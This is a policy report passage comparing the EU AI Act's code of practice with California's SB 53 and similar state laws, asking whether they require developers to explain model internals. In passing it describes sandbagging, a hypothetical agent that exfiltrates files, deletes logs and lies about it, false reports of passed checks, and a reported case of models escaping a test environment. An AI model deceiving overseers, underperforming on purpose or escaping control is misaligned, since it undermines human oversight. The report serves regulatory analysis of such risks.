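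Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. This access could reveal a lot about the model's behaviour. The measure doesn't mention activations or gradients, although a company may choose to provide access by publishing the model's parameters.

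### Other passages on how a model works

The code lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories have to consider such sources when they identify risks, so a company might have to acknowledge that nobody can explain its model. The code then requires the company to make the risk acceptable, which it could do with filters, monitoring and a wider safety margin, without making the model explainable.

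Elsewhere the code sets a low bar for understanding a model. A signatory can skip parts of the process for a new model that is no riskier than an older "safe reference model" if it has "sufficient visibility" into the older model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this visibility for every model that the signatory developed itself. A developer therefore meets the requirement for its own model even if it cannot explain any of the model's answers.

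Measure 5.1 suggests removing training data that might make a model's chain of thought unfaithful, and lists methods for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among possible safeguards. Under Measure 7.5, a Model Report might need to state that people find a model's chain of thought harder to read than before. This would be an important warning, because a company that monitors its model by reading its reasoning would be losing a safeguard. But people can notice this change just by reading the text, and readable text may still be unfaithful.

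The code's glossary comes closest to addressing the model's computation. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, which roughly means that the results are accurate for the setting of the test. One way to show this is with reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'". A company that relied on such traces would have to show that they reflect the computation. But the glossary lists them only as an example, alongside large samples and repeated runs, and a company can use those instead.

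These passages let people inspect a model or give them a reason to, but none requires anyone to reach a conclusion about how the model produces its outputs. If an evaluator received every activation, understood none of them and reported only test scores, the company would still have provided the access that Appendix 3.4 describes.

### Two imaginary Model Reports

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable chatbots, each trained to refuse questions about chemical weapons. Alder's Model Report relies on behavioural tests: scores from large sets of dangerous questions, the results of several weeks in which experts tried to trick the model, and a test of how much dangerous information a version without safety training can provide. An independent evaluator queried the model for 20 business days and read its chains of thought. Alder concludes that the model refuses reliably and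 that a separate filter catches most of the remaining dangerous answers.

Birch's report contains the same tests and scores. Birch's researchers also analysed the model's activations and found that its refusals depend more on certain phrases than on how dangerous the substance is. Birch therefore strengthened its filter against questions that avoid those phrases.

Birch's report is better evidence of how its model will respond when someone words a question differently, but Alder's report could still satisfy every measure on the contents of a Model Report. The code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but not interpretability. The list is not exhaustive, so Birch's analysis can also count as an evaluation, but nothing in the list suggests that Alder left out a required step.

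The code could even put companies that study their models' internals, such as Birch, at a disadvantage. Signatories must report all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, along with the limitations of their safeguards, so Birch has to tell the AI Office that its model's refusals depend on wording. Alder's model may have the same weakness, but Alder has no such finding to report because it hasn't studied its model's internals.

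Signatories must leave a safety margin that reflects uncertainty about their tests and the chance that people will get around their safeguards. Since Alder doesn't know why its model refuses, the AI Office could reasonably expect a wider margin from it than from Birch. But the code doesn't specify how wide the margin must be, and Alder could argue that its filter and weeks of adversarial testing already provide a wide enough margin.

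Alder has a harder case to make about sandbagging, the tendency of some models to underperform in tests. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise this risk with techniques that are at least state of the art. Its examples are all ways of changing the test or the model and observing the result, such as allowing more computing time, providing better tools or training the model further. But Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to activations may also help evaluators detect sandbagging. If experiments show that it works better than behavioural tests, the state of the art could change, and a report without it could fall short of the requirement.

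Even then, Alder would only have to use the method, not explain its model. A detector trained on activations might flag sandbagging accurately even if nobody knew what it was responding to. The code could therefore come to require evidence from a model's internals while the model's computation remained unexplained.

The AI Office doesn't have to accept either report. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can demand further information from a provider and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Its first formal requests, in August 2026, covered independent external evaluations among other subjects. The Office could therefore ask Alder why it thinks the refusals will hold, though Alder would be allowed to answer only that it had tested them extensively.

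### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code sets deadlines for these reports, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them, and indirect involvement also counts.

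| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how the company is responding. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. Because a company can miss harm that occurs in someone else's product, it must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the media and research papers, and make it easy for users and other companies to report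 them.

Under the code, the company's "root cause analysis" describes which outputs led to the incident and what helped to produce them, "including the inputs used" and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around. It does not have to explain the model itself. Suppose someone divides the job of breaking into a hospital's network into harmless-looking steps and gets a chatbot's help with them. The company could report the questions and answers and explain that its filter checked each message separately. This would help the company repair the filter and might alert the AI Office to similar filters elsewhere, but it would not explain why the model, which received the whole conversation, failed to refuse.

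Under the glossary's definition of "including", inputs and failed safeguards are only the minimum, and a pattern of activations could count as another factor that contributed to the outputs. The code also requires companies to investigate the causes of incidents. But they only have to report "to the best of their knowledge", so a company that looked and found no internal cause could say so and still comply.

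The company can also close the case without finding one. The code treats an incident as resolved once the company has adopted measures, possibly just a new filter, to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks.

If the company's explanation goes no further than the filter, the AI Office will struggle to investigate the rest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a method for investigating AI incidents, classifies investigators by what they can access. The model's owner has the weights, training data and training records. A business that uses someone else's model typically has its own logs and instructions. A regulator investigating after an incident usually has only inputs, outputs and other externally visible behaviour, and needs the owner's cooperation to see anything else.

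## What California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and overlaps with much of the EU code. Developers of the largest models must write a framework for managing severe risks, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Unlike the code, SB 53 is binding, and companies have to publish most of the documents themselves. But these documents can be much shorter and more general than a Model Report.

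### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The earlier bill would have required developers of very large models to rigorously test them for safety and reduce the risks, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

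Newsom then convened a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, along with Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which based its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law applies this idea by relying on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

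SB 53 as enacted requires much more process disclosure than mechanistic transparency. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

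### The framework

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or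 evading the control of its developer or user. Information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form does not count, so a chatbot that repeats a passage about nerve agents from a public textbook would not create a catastrophic risk under the law.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether a model has reached them, applies safeguards and reviews the results before release. They also include its internal governance, its security for unreleased weights and its use of outside assessors. The company must also explain how it manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

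The word "approaches" leaves companies a great deal of freedom. A developer could cover risk assessment by writing that it assesses every risk by testing the model's behaviour. One of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a framework might have to address interpretability if the industry came to agree on it, though the company would still only have to describe its approach.

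SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. A developer that promised to examine a model's activations before every release would break the law by skipping that step. The statute can therefore make interpretability work compulsory, but only for a company that has volunteered to do it. The company could later withdraw the promise by publishing a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Because the framework is binding, a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep ambitious research commitments out of it.

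### Reports on new and internal models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The results are likely to include behavioural evidence, such as how the model performed on questions about weapons. But a summary can be short, and the statute does not require the company to publish the questions, the scoring method or samples of the model's answers. A full Model Report gives EU officials much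 more information, but it might be entirely confidential, whereas the Californian report is open to the public.

Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office accepts these summaries confidentially through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This requirement is useful because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. But it covers the company's conclusions about the risk, which the company could reach without investigating how the model works.

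### Redactions, false statements and whistleblowers

Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not itself entitle the Office of Emergency Services to see the unredacted version.

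The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. For example, a developer might announce that it has found the mechanism behind its model's refusals and that no rewording of a prompt can defeat it. If the developer knows that its researchers have found no such thing, the statement could be illegal. The rule discourages companies from overstating what they understand, but staying silent does not violate it.

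Whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

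This protection could matter for mechanistic transparency. An interpretability researcher might discover that a model's safeguards depend on a few phrases, and the company might omit the finding from its public summary. If the finding revealed a substantial danger, a researcher whose job includes assessing such risks could lawfully report it to the Attorney General. SB 53 does not extend this protection to contractors or former employees.

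The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to publish its transparency report would face no civil penalty under it.

### When a model deceives its developer

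A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The statute lists four kinds of incident. Three of them require harm: someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights and this results in death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises; or a loss of control over a model causes death or injury. The fourth requires no harm and comes closest to a model's inner workings. It covers a frontier model that meets all of these conditions:

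- It "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".
- It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer".
- It does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- It does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The statute does not define deception, but the clause refers to techniques that a model uses, and people can often observe those. Suppose a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks by itself, sends files to an outside server, deletes the record from its activity log and then writes that it never used the network. A developer with a backup of the log could establish all of this without examining the model's activations. A strict reader might conclude that the developer also has to show what was going on inside the model, because in ordinary speech deception implies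 an intention to mislead, but courts infer people's intentions from their conduct.

Other cases are less clear. An agent might report that a security check passed when it failed, but language models often make mistakes, so the false report might not be deceptive. The developer could rerun the task many times, varying whether a failed check would stop the agent from finishing its work. If the false reports appeared only in the runs where it would, an honest mistake would be an unlikely explanation.

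An analysis of the model's internals might strengthen the case. If the activations correctly represented the failure while the model was writing that the check had passed, it would be hard to argue that the model had misread the result. However, the clause does not require this analysis, and 15 days is a short time in which to do it.

The clause is about behaviour, so a finding about a model's internals is at most supporting evidence. Researchers might identify a pattern of activations that accompanies deceptive answers in a laboratory test, but if the model had never deceived its developer outside such a test, there would be no incident to report.

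They could be most useful for the last condition, because to decide whether an episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a developer has to judge what the model might do in a more dangerous setting. An agent might hide a trivial coding error for reasons that would never lead it to hide a cyberattack, or the same mechanism could produce both kinds of concealment. Understanding the mechanism would allow a much better prediction. Without that understanding, the developer has to extrapolate from the model's behaviour and capabilities, and it may prefer the interpretation that requires no report.

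The clause also does not cover some ways a model can escape control. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A model can exploit a flaw in its test environment without misleading anyone, and if nobody is injured, the incident may not fit any of the four categories. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, sought recommendations on expanding the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

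Another weakness is that the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer has nothing to report if its model deceives it successfully. A company's framework must describe how it identifies incidents, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed an amendment that would require companies to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

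A developer that discovers deception does not have to explain what caused it. California's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The EU code requires a root cause analysis, though that analysis can cover only the inputs and the failed safeguards. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

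### Which models the threshold misses

All of these reporting duties depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations, and some of the most capable models fall below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less training compute than this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many used far less.

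SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for desirable outputs. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would qualify as a frontier model. Some Claude models might also qualify if Kaplan's figure leaves out part of post-training, but if it includes everything, most of the 2026 models are outside the definition.

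The method of counting computing power may still leave gaps. If a developer trains a small model on text generated by a much larger one, the statute does not specify whether the larger model's training counts towards the total. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the original training run counts towards that model's total. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so the company could argue that it used too little itself to qualify.

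If Anthropic had trained even one frontier model, it would be a large frontier developer under SB 53, given its revenue, and would need a framework. But the framework would have to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report on a Claude model below the threshold or tell the state if that model deceived the company. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Its whistleblower protections are wider because they refer to foundation models of any size, so they could cover an employee who warned the Attorney General about a dangerous model that the company didn't have to report on.

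The EU threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but falls outside SB 53. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed SB 53's threshold of 10^26. These ranges don't show how many of the most capable models the laws will cover, because better training methods can improve a model without more training compute.

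Kaplan's data, as reported by IT之家, show that a single measure of training can be a poor guide to capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same prediction error after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3 but scored 12 points lower. These figures concern prediction error rather than computing power, but regulators can draw a similar lesson about compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute thresholds only to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, update the thresholds, and add other metrics.

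By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that set the law's threshold. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when only the developer knows how much computing it used. Outsiders could more easily repeat a capability test, but a company might not know whether it was covered until it had trained the model. The Legislature would have to enact any change.

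### Training data

SB 53 does not require a summary of training data, but a separate Californian law, AB 2013, has required one since 1 January 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Under AB 2013, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a developer must post documentation on its website about the data used to train a generative AI system before making the system available to Californians. The duty covers systems released since 2022 and applies again whenever the developer substantially modifies one.

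AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it applies to many models that SB 53 does not cover. xAI has challenged it in court, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. The dispute concerns the data used to train the model. As with the EU summary, a developer can write the documentation the law requires without examining the finished model.

### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

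Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Ziosi and colleagues write that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. Faster reporting helps the state respond but gives developers even less time to find out why a model misbehaved.

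Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about a model will depend on what the auditors measure it against.

If the standard is the developer's own framework, an auditor mainly has to compare promises with records. For example, if a company promises to test every model on chemical weapons questions and withhold any model that answers more than 1% of them, the auditor would check that the company ran the test, counted the answers correctly and followed the rule. A careful auditor might repeat the test, which would produce behavioural evidence, but would have no reason to examine the weights. If the company also promised to analyse the model's internals, the auditor would have to check that too. Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its promises, but it cannot make up for inadequate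 promises.

An auditor examining the model itself could instead assess, for example, whether its refusals are reliable enough for release. The auditor could choose tests the company had not considered and ask for access to activations. This would be more informative, but it requires a standard for sufficient reliability, and laws built on companies' own frameworks do not provide one.

California is now adding the verification that SB 53 lacked. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the organisations' task as evaluating systems and models "for compliance with applicable laws and standards". The organisations could examine a model directly, but when assessing compliance with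 SB 53 they would still largely be checking a company against its own framework.

The recommendations Newsom released in November would have the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall to 48 hours and that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Companies now hire their own auditors, and a METR staff member told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

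Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the proposals would give evaluators full access to the people and information they need, and would require companies to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. This wider definition of what must be reported would remove much of the uncertainty about what counts as deception. Full access might also let evaluators study a model's internals, but the main proposals concern standards, testing, shutdown and limits on using AI to develop AI. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

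Ziosi and colleagues identify several early choices about applying the existing law that could shape it for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through information about incidents. They also argue that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. More detailed frameworks would make it easier to hold companies to their commitments, and better evaluators could produce stronger behavioural evidence, but neither would require companies to explain a model.

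The table applies the three questions from the start of this report to the main duties in both jurisdictions. For the EU's most advanced models, it describes the duties of companies that signed the code.

| Duty | What the developer describes | Who receives it | Could it fully comply without examining internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation | Design, training, data | Authorities, on request | Yes, on the likelier reading of "parameters" |
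| EU: information for other companies | Capabilities, limitations, some data | Companies building on the model | Yes |
| EU: training-content summary | Data | Public | Yes |
| EU: Safety and Security Framework | Organisation | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Yes |
| EU: Model Report | Organisation, behaviour | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Yes, unless the state of the art comes to require it |
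| EU: serious incident report | Behaviour, failed safeguards | Authorities | Yes |
| California: frontier AI framework | Organisation | Public | Yes, unless the company promises otherwise |
| California: transparency report | Intended uses; for large developers, risk assessments | Public | Yes, unless the company's framework promises otherwise |
| California: internal-use summary | Risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
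| California: critical incident report | Behaviour, harm | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if danger is imminent | Yes, even for deception |
| California: AB 2013 documentation | Data | Public | Yes |

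## What developers have published under these laws

Developers have published dozens of training-content summaries under the AI Act, along with safety frameworks and model reports of the kind SB 53 requires. These documents show how companies interpret their duties, but readers cannot tell from them what a company left out or what it would have published if no law had applied. Publication dates can help show whether a law had an effect. If a company publishes nothing for a year and then releases a document in the week before fines begin, the law probably influenced its decision.

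### Who published a training-content summary

Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of the training data for each new model, but for months outsiders could find none from the largest developers. The think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of the training data. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the rules required.

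The five documents the researchers found came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash, Bria AI and Microsoft. The Swiss summary, for a family of models called Apertus, scored highest. Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model scored lowest. It resembled the official template but did not use the template's title. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

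*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published in Tech Policy Press, reported that open-source developers were leading in transparency. But groups that already publish their data and methods might have written similar summaries without the Act, so their summaries are weak evidence that the Act works.

The large developers published summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before the AI Office could start fining companies. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries by 7 August. Two of the January study's three authors work at the lab. Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*,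 now lists 80 summaries, plus another 46 models whose summaries the lab could not find but thinks the Act requires. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent formal requests in late August to more than 30 companies without summaries.

These counts do not give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. The lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI may not have to publish a separate one if it built Sol from Luna. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of fines prompted more summaries than the duty itself did.

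The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency (the quality of the information) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

| Grade (including + grades) | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Most of the A grades went to small or publicly funded developers, such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. All 17 graded summaries from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got a D+ for usefulness. The lab treats the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a low grade does not prove a breach of the Act. Some companies can also earn a high grade more easily. Bria AI, for example, trains only on licensed data, for which the template calls for very little detail.

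### What one summary contains

OpenAI met the deadline for its more recent *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The summary is dated 2 September, the day before OpenAI released the model in the EU. It is seven pages long and follows the template's sections in order.

OpenAI ticked the highest of the three size ranges for text, images, audio and video. The text could therefore amount to 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages released in dated versions, and it does not specify which versions it used. A publisher checking whether its articles were in the training data would not know which versions to search.

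In the part of the template for listing the most-scraped domains, OpenAI described types of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals", and named no domains. This is hard to reconcile with the template, but the AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled.

OpenAI gives the period of data collection as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. That period starts more than two years before the company existed, and OpenAI does not explain who collected the early material. Asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, it answers "Other" instead of yes or no, and describes "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It is more specific about synthetic data, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated it.

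All of this is process disclosure. The summary mentions filtering "for quality and safety" several times but never lists what dangerous material, if any, OpenAI removed.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

The best-known developers account for a tiny share of downloadable models. Most downloadable models are on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models and datasets, where anyone can post a model or dataset with a descriptive page called a card. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, investigated how often users who post there refer to the Act.

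They collected the public repositories created by 2 September 2026, containing more than 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and 73 million commits (records of changes to files). They searched for the Act's name, abbreviation and official number, and two people independently classified the 3,332 matches, agreeing on 96%. More than half the matches were not in English or were irrelevant, for instance because "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of Solomon Islands.

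Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. About 81% of these contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, such as a reminder that users in the EU must follow the Act. The researchers observe that these statements focus on who is responsible for complying and rarely on how anyone has complied. Users also alleged 15 violations in discussions, ten of them raised by the same person.

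The study measures whether repositories mention the Act, which doesn't show whether their developers comply with it. Article 53 probably doesn't apply to many of the repositories, because they hold datasets, demonstrations or narrow models. A developer could also publish a perfect training-content summary without naming the Act, or name the Act without complying with it. One developer claimed that its model was not a general-purpose model because its training had used less than 10^23 operations, but that figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, not the Act.

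Very few of the cards are likely to explain how a model works. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier review that scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. The reviewed cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 large developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose to the public. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

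Companies changed less than the fall suggests. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the researchers revised the indicators that year and raised the bar for several. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the researchers fell from 74% to 30%.

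Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 36 concern its distribution and use. The remaining 30 concern the model itself, but mostly how the company tested, protected and released it. Seven of these cover test results, or the details an outsider would need to reproduce or interpret them.

None of the indicators measures whether anyone understands the model's internals. The closest gives credit for "a detailed description of the model architecture", and another for releasing the weights. A company could therefore score 100 without having studied how its model produces an answer. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, which includes size and architecture. The EU code requires signatories to have the size and architecture ready for the AI Office,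 so its officials can learn things about these models that the public cannot.

The index came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the AI Office could issue fines, so it works better as a baseline than as a test of either law. Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to disclosures about how people may use the models. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

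### Frameworks and system cards in California

It is even harder to tell what SB 53 has added, because many developers had safety frameworks before it applied. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025 and note that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary.

Those frameworks combine commitments about process with thresholds for behaviour. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability for each. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits, under which its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and lie less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. Testers can check all these thresholds by observing what the model does. The rest of such a framework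 covers process, including who approves a release and how the company guards the weights.

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, along with security and incident response. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the new framework a weaker alternative, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by pointing to the company's support for SB 53 and its extensive reports, among other things.

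The Attorney General can enforce the statutory framework, but perhaps not a more ambitious promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. In his review of Anthropic's voluntary policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, which a developer can include in a system card, the long document that companies often publish with a new model. Companies published system cards before the law, and the cards usually contain far more than it requires, so readers cannot easily tell which disclosures resulted from the law. This is even harder to tell for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models seem to fall below the law's compute threshold.

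The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how detailed the behavioural evidence can be. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, one test gave the model a harmful side task to complete alongside its main one. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of deliberate underperformance or refusal. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that this assumption would fail just when a model became capable enough to be dangerous. Checking more transcripts would not settle the disagreement, because a model that successfully hid its intentions would leave no sign of them in the text.

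### Evidence from internals that no law required

A company can try to get around this problem by examining the model's activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card for that model describes internal patterns that seemed to accompany its recognition of artificial test scenarios. Anthropic's researchers suppressed these patterns to see whether the model would behave worse, and in some cases it did.

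California could not have required this analysis. Anthropic released the model on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, and the law took effect three months later. The EU code already applied to signatories such as Anthropic, but it did not clearly require the analysis and did not require Anthropic to publish it.

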